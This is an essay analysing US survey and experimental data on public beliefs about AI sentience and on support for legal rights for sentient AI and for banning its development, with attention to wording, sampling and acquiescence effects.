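People who become convinced that AI can feel might want to protect it or to stop anyone from building more of it. Researchers have looked for such effects by adding the word "sentient" to a survey statement, by comparing people who see a mind in AI with people who don't, and by describing a sentient AI to people and then measuring their attitudes. These methods measure different things. A respondent who is certain that no machine will ever suffer can still agree that a suffering machine should have rights, so we can learn little from that answer about people who believe in AI sentience.

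### Adding the word "sentient"

In 2023, the AIMS researchers measured some attitudes toward both AI in general and sentient AI, and Anthis and colleagues compared the results. The last two columns below give the difference in percentage points and its 95% confidence interval. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they are calculated from the full sample sizes, which include respondents who gave no opinion.

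| Attitude | All AIs | Sentient AIs | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 | 7.1 to 14.7 |
| Supports welfare standards | 42.9% | 57.5% | 14.6 | 10.5 to 18.7 |
| Thinks they deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 | 11.5 to 19.3 |
| Opposes their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 | −1.3 to 6.9 |

Support for legal rights was 11 points higher for sentient AI than for all AIs, but specifying sentience may not have caused the difference, because this wasn't a randomised test. The figures for sentient AI come from the main wave and those for all AIs come from the supplement, so different people answered. The questionnaires also differed, with more of the supplement being about the dangers of AI.

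The question about banning the development of sentient AI gives some idea of how much that could matter, because its wording was identical in both surveys. Support for the ban was 61.5% in the main wave and 69.5% in the supplement, a difference of 8 points. If answers to the other questions were also 8 points less sympathetic to AI in the supplement, the word "sentient" would account for only about 3 points of the gap on legal rights and about 7 points of the gaps on welfare standards and respect.

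The result on exploitation suggests that the distortion was smaller than that. If the supplement had reduced sympathy for AI in general, it should also have reduced opposition to exploiting AI, where the gap is only 2.8 points. Unless the word "sentient" made people less opposed to exploitation, the change of questionnaire can explain no more than about 3 points, or 7 at the top of the confidence interval. The word itself would then account for at least 4 points of the gap on legal rights, and probably more.

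Exploitation may be the exception because the word already suggests a victim. Respondents who read about the exploitation of AI may already picture a machine that can be harmed, so specifying that it can feel adds little.

More than a quarter of people with an opinion would give legal rights to AI in general, about seven-tenths of the share who would give them to sentient AI. For treating AI with respect, the ratio is nearly eight-tenths. So most of the support doesn't seem to depend on being told that the AI can feel. Some respondents may have been thinking of future sentient machines anyway, since AIMS defines robots and AIs broadly enough to include entities that don't exist yet. Others may think people should be polite to machines whatever the machines feel.

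In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues suggested that people who think sentient AI is impossible might support sentient AI in principle without supporting rights for AI generally. The 2023 gap fits that suggestion. The researchers avoided explicit hypotheticals ("if an AI were sentient") because they worried that people would interpret them differently in different years, which would undermine the comparison between waves. As a result, respondents who reject the premise have no obvious way to answer. They can accept the premise for the sake of answering, disagree, or choose "no opinion", and these three responses are counted very differently in the published percentages.

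### How far belief and support can overlap

None of this shows whether the people who support rights or a ban are the same people who think AI is sentient. Anthis and colleagues report how many people hold each belief and support each policy, but the main text of their paper doesn't break down support by belief. The totals still limit how large or small the overlap between these groups can be.

In 2023, 18.8% of respondents thought that some existing AI was sentient, and 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Assume for the moment that both are percentages of the same group. Even if every believer supported rights, believers would make up only half of the supporters:

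18.8 / 37.7 ≈ 0.50.

At least half of the people who want legal rights for sentient AI would then be people who aren't convinced that any exists. But the 37.7% leaves out people with no opinion on rights. If their share was the same as in 2021, counting them lowers support to about 32% and the minimum share of supporters who aren't convinced from half to roughly two-fifths.

More people believed that sentient AI is possible (38.2%) than supported AI rights (32%). These percentages alone are consistent with every supporter of rights believing that sentient AI is possible, or with none of them believing it.

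We can learn more about the ban with the same method, because the ban is more popular. When people with no opinion are included in the total, about 51% of the 2023 sample supported it. Even if everyone who thought AI was already sentient supported the ban, more than three-fifths of its supporters didn't share that belief. If everyone who thought sentient AI was possible supported the ban, a quarter of its supporters would still be people who thought sentient AI was impossible or weren't sure, so their support can't come from a firm belief that it is coming.

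Another calculation concerns people who want to ban sentient AI and also think it deserves respect. If 61.5% hold one view and 71.1% hold the other, and both percentages refer to the same people, the two groups can't avoid each other completely:

61.5 + 71.1 − 100 = 32.6.

At least about 33% must both support the ban and agree with the statement about respect. This minimum depends on how many respondents had no opinion. If 17% had no opinion on each statement, as was typical in 2021, then 51% of the whole sample supported the ban, 59% agreed with the statement about respect, and the minimum share holding both views falls to 10%.

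The true overlap is almost certainly larger than either minimum, which would require supporters of the ban to reject respect as often as mathematically possible. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that support for bans was uncorrelated with moral consideration for sentient AI. If the two views are also unrelated here, the best estimate is that about 44% of people with an opinion on both hold both views (0.615 × 0.711). By the same reasoning, about 23% would support both the ban and legal rights, though the minimum for that pair is zero because 61.5 and 37.7 total just under 100. These estimates are rough because they apply a result about averages of several statements to single statements. Still, they suggest that many Americans want nobody to create sentient AI but would treat it decently if someone did.

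### People who see minds in AI

Pauketat and colleagues let anyone download and reuse the AIMS data, and respondents in the main waves answered the questions about belief as well as the policy statements. A researcher could easily compare support for the ban, for legal rights and for the importance of AI welfare among people who answered yes, no or "not sure" to the question about existing AI.

About 220 people in the 2023 wave thought that some AI was sentient, and about 490 thought that none was. With the roughly 15% who would have no opinion on a given policy excluded, the margin of error for the difference in support between the two groups would be about 9 points. Combining the 2023 and 2024 waves would reduce it to about 6 points, which is precise enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

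The question order would also complicate any comparison of support with beliefs about sentience, because the policy statements come first. Someone who has just endorsed legal rights for sentient machines may be reluctant to say, a few minutes later, that such machines could never exist.

Correlations from the 2021 wave offer a less direct answer. In AIMS, the ban belongs to an index of caution, legal rights to an index of support for activism on behalf of sentient AI, and the statement about the importance of AI welfare to an index of concern for how people treat AI. Pauketat and colleagues report that their measures of moral consideration, which include mind perception, tended to rise together. People who see more of a mind in today's AI therefore seem to be somewhat more sympathetic to sentient AI, but this pattern does not extend to the caution index, which includes the ban.

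But the link between seeing minds in AI and sympathizing with it may be weaker than it sounds. The AIMS index of anthropomorphism has four questions, including how far the average robot has consciousness and how far the average digital simulation has emotions, so it comes very close to measuring belief in AI sentience. Pauketat and colleagues found that the index predicted moral consideration less strongly and less consistently than techno-animism, the belief in machine spirits, did. Thinking of a robot as something like a living presence apparently matters more than thinking it has experiences.

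In 2021, respondents who agreed more strongly that most people important to them think AI can't have feelings tended to show more moral concern for AI and more caution about developing it. Pauketat and colleagues couldn't explain either result and point out that a measure with only one question is unreliable. Perhaps people notice their friends' scepticism mainly when they don't share it. Those who agreed would then partly be people who take AI feelings seriously themselves, and such people are both more sympathetic and more wary. This is a guess, but it could be tested with the open data.

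*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) examined a much wider range of traits in a preregistered online survey of 300 Americans. These included how much people think about the future, favour social hierarchies and feel threatened by AI, and how open they are to new experiences. The strongest predictors of moral consideration were substratism, identification as a science fiction fan, techno-animism and positive emotions towards AI.

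Substratism, or prejudice against non-biological minds, explains less than it seems to. AIMS uses a short measure of it with two statements, that artificial beings always count for less than humans morally and that humans have the right to use them however they want. Someone who agrees with these has already more or less declined to give AI moral consideration. The science fiction result is more informative, because someone can be a fan of science fiction without holding any particular view about rights.

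Pauketat and Anthis treated mind perception as one form of moral consideration, alongside support for AI rights and donations to charities, rather than as a predictor of it. Their factor analysis, which identifies measures that rise and fall together, sorted the eight measures into three groups: mind perception, practical consideration, and what they call psychological expansion. Because mind perception and practical consideration fell into separate groups, knowing that a person sees feelings in machines leaves a good deal of uncertainty about what the person would do for them.

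The survey also bears on whether the same belief might make people both sympathetic and hostile. It distinguished realistic threat, the fear that AI will take resources or endanger people, from identity threat, the sense that AI undermines what is distinctive about being human. In their later paper on world-making, Pauketat and colleagues report that respondents who felt more realistic threat were less supportive of AI welfare policies, while those who felt more identity threat attributed more mind to AI. Support for AI rights was greatest among those who felt moderate identity threat.

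This makes psychological sense, because a machine that can only calculate doesn't challenge human uniqueness, so anyone who feels challenged must already see something human in it. The pattern could also explain why belief in AI minds doesn't reliably predict people's views on policy. Some people who see a mind will want to protect it and others will want to keep it from existing, and these reactions may cancel out in a national average. However, with 300 participants, a curved relationship like this could easily be due to chance, and it needs to be replicated in a larger sample.

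Bullock and colleagues' larger study of who supports bans doesn't fill the gap, because their models don't include whether people think AI is sentient.

Correlations also don't show which attitude came first. People's beliefs about whether something has a mind may shape their views on how to treat it, but there is evidence for the reverse. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people attributed more mind and more capacity for pain to digital characters that had been harmed. In another study, people who imagined someone treating a robot kindly came to see more of a mind in it. Someone who already sympathises with machines might therefore conclude that they can feel, which would produce the same correlation between belief in sentience and support for rights.

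### Describing a machine that can feel

An experiment can establish the direction of causation because researchers randomly assign who reads about a sentient machine. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four such experiments with 2,702 US adults recruited through Prolific. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, searches for information and summarises it, and the descriptions differed only in Corion's mental life.

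In the sentient version, participants read seven statements, including one that Corion has a wide range of moods and emotions, and a short example in which a cool breeze gives Corion intense pleasure and leaves it content for a long time. In the matched non-sentient version, Corion has no moods or emotions and feels nothing when the breeze arrives. All participants then read about a workday when Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop.

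Next, participants rated Corion's mind and gave their views on robots and AIs in general. These views covered how people should treat robots and AIs (for example, whether they deserve respect), whether fairness applies to them, whether AI may be harmful, and whether to ban advanced kinds of AI. The ban score averaged answers about the three bans in the AIMS caution index, which cover AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids.

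The first experiment varied only Corion's autonomy, meaning its capacity to govern itself, and the second varied only its sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so some participants read about a Corion that had feelings but couldn't act on its own initiative, and others read about one that was independent but had no feelings.

The description did change beliefs about Corion's sentience. In the second experiment, people who read the non-sentient version rated Corion's sentience at 6 out of 100 on average, while those who read the sentient version rated it at 69. The table shows how much the sentient version changed more general attitudes, measured in Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The values for the third and fourth experiments are converted from the published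 F statistics using d ≈ 2√(F/df), where df is the error degrees of freedom.

| Effect of reading that Corion is sentient | Experiment 2 (256 people) | Experiment 3 (741 people) | Experiment 4 (1,451 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of AI | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AI may be harmful | 0.32 | Not significant | Not significant |
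| Support for bans | 0.30 | −0.15 | About 0 |

The effects on moral attitudes are small but consistent, and even the one that is not statistically significant (p = 0.054) is about the same size as the others. Changing people's beliefs about a machine's feelings evidently makes them more sympathetic to AI.

In the second experiment, though, describing Corion as having vivid feelings instead of almost none made participants only slightly more sympathetic to AI in general. Their average answer about the treatment of AI moved by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was small partly because participants read about one AI and then gave opinions on all of them. Someone could object to Corion's overtime without worrying about a robotic vacuum cleaner. Sympathy for Corion itself may have risen a good deal more.

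These results also make the AIMS comparison between "all AIs" and "sentient AIs" more believable. If answers to the AIMS statements follow a bell curve, adding the word "sentient" shifted opinion on legal rights, welfare standards and respect by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The experiments, which were randomised unlike the AIMS comparison, shifted moral attitudes by 0.24 to 0.41. The AIMS wording specifies which machines a statement covers, while the experiments change the reader's impression of a single machine. Still, the similar sizes make it less likely that the AIMS gap is just an accident of two different questionnaires.

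Pauketat, Shank and colleagues also report an average effect across all outcomes of 0.90 for sentience, compared with 0.70 for autonomy. These averages could easily mislead someone interested in policy because they include ratings of how much sentience and mind participants saw in Corion. Those ratings changed greatly because the descriptions were directly about Corion's sentience and mind.

Describing an AI as autonomous also increased sympathy. In the first experiment, participants read nothing about whether Corion could feel, but those who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience much higher (d = 1.30) and thought people should treat AI better (d = 0.44). In the fourth, participants gave AI the least moral consideration when Corion had neither autonomy nor feelings, and having both gave no clear advantage over having one. So companies could make people more sympathetic to AI by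 selling systems that act on their own, even if those systems never talk about emotions.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *World-Making*, Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ladak, Harris and Anthis as evidence that people care more about an AI when they think it has emotional faculties. The study was a conjoint experiment on the moral consideration of AI, meaning it varied several features of an imagined AI at once to compare how much each one mattered. Other studies cited in *World-Making* found that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot with emotional faculties, and that people see more of these faculties in social robots than in industrial ones.

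The results for bans are much less consistent. Reading about a sentient Corion raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and left it unchanged in the fourth. The average effect across the three, weighted by sample size, is about −0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so any general effect must be small. But the results of the second and third experiments differ by more than chance would normally produce, so the circumstances probably mattered too.

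Pauketat, Shank and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the experiments' results differed. The third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, when people may have been more worried about real AI than about Corion, a fictional assistant. People may also take sentience to include more than feeling. In a pilot study, participants asked to rank the capacities associated with sentience emphasised pleasure, pain and moods, but also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion could feel also rated it as far more autonomous (d = 1.64), although the description didn't mention its independence. The third and fourth experiments specified how autonomous Corion was, so participants had less to infer.

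That would explain why sentience made AI seem more harmful only in the second experiment, since autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. It explains support for bans less well. If people wanted to ban sentient AI because they imagined it as autonomous, describing an AI as autonomous should also have raised support for bans, but it never did so significantly. This isn't decisive, because autonomy raised perceived harm only slightly, and any resulting effect on support for bans would have been smaller still and easy to miss. In the first experiment, for example, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28, and perceived harm had a correlation of 0.51 with support for bans. That implies an effect on support for bans of about 0.14. The observed effect was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 254 people.

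The ban score is also limited because only one of its three statements is about sentience. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues got consistent results without that statement, so the findings concern bans on advanced AI in general. Corion, described as a happy assistant that enjoys the weather, might also be the wrong stimulus, because a reader who supports a ban for Thomas Metzinger's reasons would want to know whether it suffers. An experiment could describe a contented Corion to some people and a miserable one to others, without saying how autonomous it is, and ask only about banning sentient AI. If only the miserable version raised support for the ban, that would be the first good evidence that people support it partly out of pity for machines.

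## How samples and question wording change the results

Participants in the Corion experiments and in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues came from Prolific, while the main AIMS waves use commercial panels. In late 2024, Sentience Institute put the AIMS questions to 1,099 people from the panels and 1,510 from Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two groups on 82% of the items.

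| | Panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on sentient AI (among those with an opinion) | 66% | 57% |
| Think some existing AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| Think no existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Think sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Have had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |

The 9-point gap on the ban has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Prolific respondents were more likely to say that no current AI is sentient, but also more likely to think that sentient AI is possible. Fewer of them chose "not sure" on either question.

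Samples this large can detect quite small differences, so the 82% shows that the disagreement is widespread but not that it is large. On the seven-point indices, Prolific respondents scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than panel respondents. They were less concerned about how people treat sentient AI, but they also felt less threatened by AI and were less cautious about developing it.

Prolific sets no quotas for education or income. About 51% of the Prolific sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the panel sample, and fewer than 1% had not finished high school, compared with 10%. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and less religious. The researchers weighted the panel answers on six census traits but the Prolific answers on only age, sex and race or ethnicity. Differences in education, politics and familiarity with AI might explain why the two samples disagree.

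### What demographics explain

Pauketat and colleagues tested that guess with a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, a method that economists developed to study wage gaps. It divides the gap between two groups' average scores into a part that follows from their different traits and a part that doesn't. The researchers first estimate how strongly each trait goes with the score. They then multiply that estimate by the difference in the trait between the groups and add up the results:

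gap = sum of (difference in each trait × effect of that trait) + unexplained remainder.

The panel sample was more conservative than the Prolific sample. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), they averaged 3.14 and 2.83, a difference of 0.31. If scores were 0.1 points higher for each step towards conservatism, politics would explain 0.031 points of the gap between the two samples' scores.

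Moral concern across 11 kinds of AI averaged 2.94 in the panels and 2.51 on Prolific. Demographics explained 4.3% of this 0.43-point gap.

The 4.3% is so low partly because some traits work in opposite directions. Income explained 3.4% of the gap and politics 1.7%, but exposure to AI contributed −9.1%. People with more exposure to AI tend to show more moral concern for it, but Prolific respondents showed less concern than panel respondents despite having more exposure.

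The panels scored 0.19 points higher than Prolific on concern for the treatment of sentient AI. Demographics alone predicted that Prolific respondents would score about 0.23 points higher than the panels. Because this predicted gap runs in the opposite direction, demographics explained −120% of the actual gap, and the model leaves 0.42 points unexplained.

Demographics explained only 7.6% of the gap between the samples on the caution index, which includes the ban. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to reproduce the panel results by adjusting Prolific data or screening out people who know a lot about AI. They suspect that the rest of the gap comes from factors they didn't measure and complicated interactions between those they did.

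This also weakens the case for the panels. If something unmeasured separates two groups of survey-takers, it could just as easily separate both from the many Americans who never join a survey site, and matching the census on six traits can't rule that out.

### Which sample is closer to the truth

The commercial panels are the better default for a national estimate because they include people whom Prolific largely misses, especially those with little education. But Prolific has a reputation for high-quality data, and the panels' respondents may be rushing through surveys to collect a reward. The 2024 comparison didn't test for this, but we can work out how careless answers would affect the results.

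Someone who picks at random from the six-point scale will agree with any statement half the time. Suppose 10% of panel respondents did so, and call the support among everyone else *s*:

0.9 × *s* + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.66, so *s* ≈ 68%.

Random answers pull results on two-option questions towards 50%, so they would make the ban look slightly less popular than it is and legal rights slightly more popular. Without them, the 37.7% who supported legal rights in 2023 would fall to about 36%. On a question with three options, such as whether any existing AI is sentient, random answers pull each option towards a third, so the 17% who said yes would fall to about 15% without them. Careless answers could explain part of the difference between the samples in how many people believe an existing AI is sentient, but they make the difference on the ban harder to explain.

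Random answers should bring average index scores closer to the neutral score of 4. The panels were closer to neutral than Prolific on support for activism (3.81 against 3.58), but further from it on caution (4.82 against 4.51) and perceived threat (4.72 against 4.47), so random answers alone probably don't explain the differences.

A habit of agreeing with statements fits the results better than random clicking does, because the panels scored higher on every index, whether its statements were friendly to AI or wary of it. Panel respondents might really be both more sympathetic to AI and more afraid of it, but that would be surprising, because Pauketat and colleagues found in the 2023 supplement that people who saw more risk in AI tended to be less sympathetic to it.

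The supplement also contained two kinds of question that could help settle this. One was an attention check that told respondents to answer "Agree". It would catch many people who click at random, but someone who agrees with everything would pass without reading it. The other kind asked whether respondents had heard of things in AI that the researchers had made up, such as a company called "Talos Systems". People who claim to recognise several of these are probably saying yes out of habit. The data are public, so anyone could check whether these people are unusually likely to support a ban.

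### People with no opinion

The table covers everyone in the 2021 sample, including people with no opinion, whom the published percentages exclude. The last column shows what support would be if everyone with no opinion came to agree.

| Statement, 2021 | Support | Oppose | No opinion | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the development of sentient AI | 48% | 35% | 17% | 65% |
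| Legal rights for sentient AI | 32% | 54% | 14% | 46% |

Legal rights for AI would lack majority support even if everyone who was undecided came to favor them. Support for a ban on sentient AI in 2021 could have ended up above or below 50%, depending on how the undecided made up their minds, so "most Americans support a ban" was true only of Americans with an opinion.

In the later surveys, the 66% majority in the 2024 panel sample would disappear if 24% of respondents had no opinion, which is well above the 2021 share. The 57% majority on Prolific would disappear if only 12% had no opinion. If as many Prolific respondents lacked an opinion as in the 2021 wave, about 47% of them supported the ban.

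Pauketat and colleagues kept respondents with no opinion in the indices, partly because dropping them could bias the results if they differ from everyone else. Dropping them could bias percentages for the same reason, though there is a reasonable case for doing so, since having no opinion isn't the same as being opposed.

Readers can easily miss whether a percentage includes people who weren't sure or had no opinion. The post *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* reports that only 23% of US adults trust AI companies to put safety over profits, then cites 63% as an example of support for slowdowns and regulation. The 23% is a share of all respondents, including those who weren't sure. The 63% matches the supplement's result for banning smarter-than-human AI, which excludes people with no opinion.

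### Agreeing with any statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People may do it to be polite, or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Answers about banning sentient AI seem especially vulnerable, because few people have considered the subject before being surveyed. In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that acquiescence may have affected their results.

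The 2023 supplement asked the pause question in two versions. One mentioned an open letter by technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The other cited critics of the letter, who expected AI research to bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support for a six-month pause was 69.1% after the first version and 65.9% after the second, a difference of only about 3 points.

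But this comparison tests framing and provides almost no evidence about acquiescence. Both versions ended by asking whether respondents would "support or oppose" the same pause, so someone inclined to say yes would have supported it either way. To detect acquiescence, a survey has to reverse the proposal itself, so that agreeing with both versions would be inconsistent.

In the supplement, respondents rated the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". Bullock and colleagues report average ratings of 4.90 for the "support" version and 3.40 for the "oppose" version on the seven-point scale. A consistent person's two ratings would add up to 8, for example a 6 and a 2. The averages add up to 8.30, so people agreed with the statements slightly more than they would have if their answers had been consistent.

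An excess of 0.30 is small. It could come entirely from 7.5% of respondents answering "agree" (6) to both statements, since each would have a total of 12, which is 4 too many (0.075 × 4 = 0.30). If they answered "somewhat agree" (5) to both, it would take 15%. These are net figures, because some people may also have disagreed with both statements, which would hide some of the acquiescence.

The table removes such people from the results on the ban, assuming they were as common in the main waves as in the supplement.

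| Survey | Published support for the ban | Without 7.5% who always agree | Without 15% who always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | 57.7% | 54% | 50% |
| Main 2023 | 61.5% | 58% | 55% |
| Supplement 2023 | 69.5% | 67% | 64% |
| Main 2024 | 66% | 63% | 60% |

Acquiescence on this scale would leave a majority among people with an opinion in every survey after 2021. The supplement also allows a harsher test. Only 26.8% of its respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for AI in general, so hardly more than that can have agreed with everything. Even if all of them did, 58% of the others would support the ban:

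(69.5 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.58.

This assumes that each person either agrees with everything or answers every question sincerely. But someone may answer sincerely about government regulation, where they have a clear view, and agree with a statement about machine sentience because they have never thought about it. A direct test would give half the sample the AIMS statement and the other half "I oppose a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Neither the 2021 questionnaire nor the 2023 supplement included the opposing statement.

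The same arithmetic applies to the gap between the panels and Prolific. If nobody on Prolific agrees out of habit and the two groups otherwise hold the same views, about 21% of panel respondents would have to agree with everything to raise support from Prolific's 57% to the panels' 66%. If 7.5% to 15% did, habitual agreement would account for about 3 to 6 of the 9 points.

### The same statement in two questionnaires

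Support for the ban was 8 points higher in the 2023 supplement than in that year's main wave, although the statement was identical and the researchers recruited both samples in the same way within a few months of each other. Pauketat and colleagues report effective sample sizes of 1,109 for the main wave and 1,082 for the supplement, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points for the gap. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

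The main wave and the supplement differed most obviously in their other questions. In the main wave, respondents saw the ban alongside statements about the welfare, exploitation and legal rights of sentient AI. The supplement also covered human extinction, smarter-than-human AI and whether humanity could control powerful systems. Few people already have an opinion on banning sentient AI, so respondents probably form one from whatever is on their mind. They may see a sentient machine as a threat after questions about extinction, and more as a potential victim after questions about cruelty.

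Other bans were also more popular in the supplement, as we would expect if this is right. Support was 5.3 points higher for banning AI-enhanced humans and 4.5 points higher for banning robot-human hybrids. The increase was largest for sentient AI, but the differences between the three increases are small enough to be due to chance.

News is another possible cause, since the supplement came slightly later, during heavy coverage of AI risk. Researchers could separate the two causes by randomly assigning respondents to answer either the questions about danger or the questions about welfare first. Pauketat and colleagues reused items in the supplement partly to compare a moral framing with one about risk and safety, but left the detailed comparison for later research.

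The main wave places the ban among statements that encourage sympathy for AI, which may lower support for the ban, and the supplement's questions may raise it, so neither figure is neutral. If a survey asked about the ban alone, or among questions on unrelated subjects, support might fall between these two figures or outside that range.

### The slaughterhouse precedent

Sentience Institute has faced similar doubts about its work on animal farming. In 2017 it found surprisingly high support for banning slaughterhouses. Oklahoma State University replicated the finding, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities later tested it with different wording. Fernandez and colleagues were also referring to the institute's farming research when they warned about a failed replication.

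If a second team asks the same question and gets a similar answer, the first result probably wasn't an accident of the sample. But respondents in both surveys may have misunderstood the statement in the same way, or agreed with it to express a general dislike of cruelty, and only a new wording can reveal that. Every published AIMS result on banning sentient AI uses the same statement, so the four surveys show that the answer is repeatable, but not that people would support an actual ban.

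The slaughterhouse result understandably invited suspicion. In the 2024 AIMS panel sample, 90% of people described themselves as meat-eaters, and banning slaughterhouses would deprive them of most of the meat they buy. Many people who agree with such a ban presumably haven't thought about how it would affect what they eat.

Support for banning sentient AI might fall less than support for closing slaughterhouses when the question is more detailed. Most people don't believe they use a sentient AI, so a ban wouldn't obviously take anything away from them. But support might still fall if respondents were told that a ban could prevent companies from building some useful systems, or that somebody would have to decide which systems count as sentient.

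### The researchers' defence

In their report on the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues argue that people weren't simply giving kind answers, because respondents also agreed with less generous statements, such as that AI should be subservient to humans and that it may be harmful. This is a good reply to the worry that people wanted to appear moral, but it does little to answer the worry about acquiescence, since people who agree with everything would agree with both kinds of statement.

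The researchers' case for simple wording is stronger. They argue that it makes the survey less demanding and avoids imposing their own meanings on respondents. A statement that explained how a ban would work, who would enforce it and what it would cost might measure support for a policy more accurately, but each detail would give respondents another reason to agree or disagree. Critics could then attribute the result to those details.

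The researchers also planned to repeat the same wording over time, which helps measure change even if a question is biased. If acquiescence adds 5 points to support for a ban in every wave, each estimate is 5 points too high, but the change between waves is still correct. The main waves also repeat the surrounding questions, which is important if those questions can move support for the ban by 8 points. This is another reason to keep the supplement out of the trend.

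Repeating a survey doesn't correct for a change in who answers it. The unweighted 2021 respondents matched the census less well than later ones, so they needed much heavier weighting. The design effect, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective size, was 1.31 in 2021, compared with 1.05 in the 2023 main wave and 1.07 in 2024. The 2021 respondents may also have differed in ways that weighting can't fix. Switching from panels to Prolific lowered support for the ban by 9 points, slightly more than the rise in the main series from 2021 to 2024, so a much smaller change in who joined the panels could have produced part of that rise. If Sentience Institute ran a Prolific sample alongside each new panel wave, it could check whether support moves in the same direction in both.
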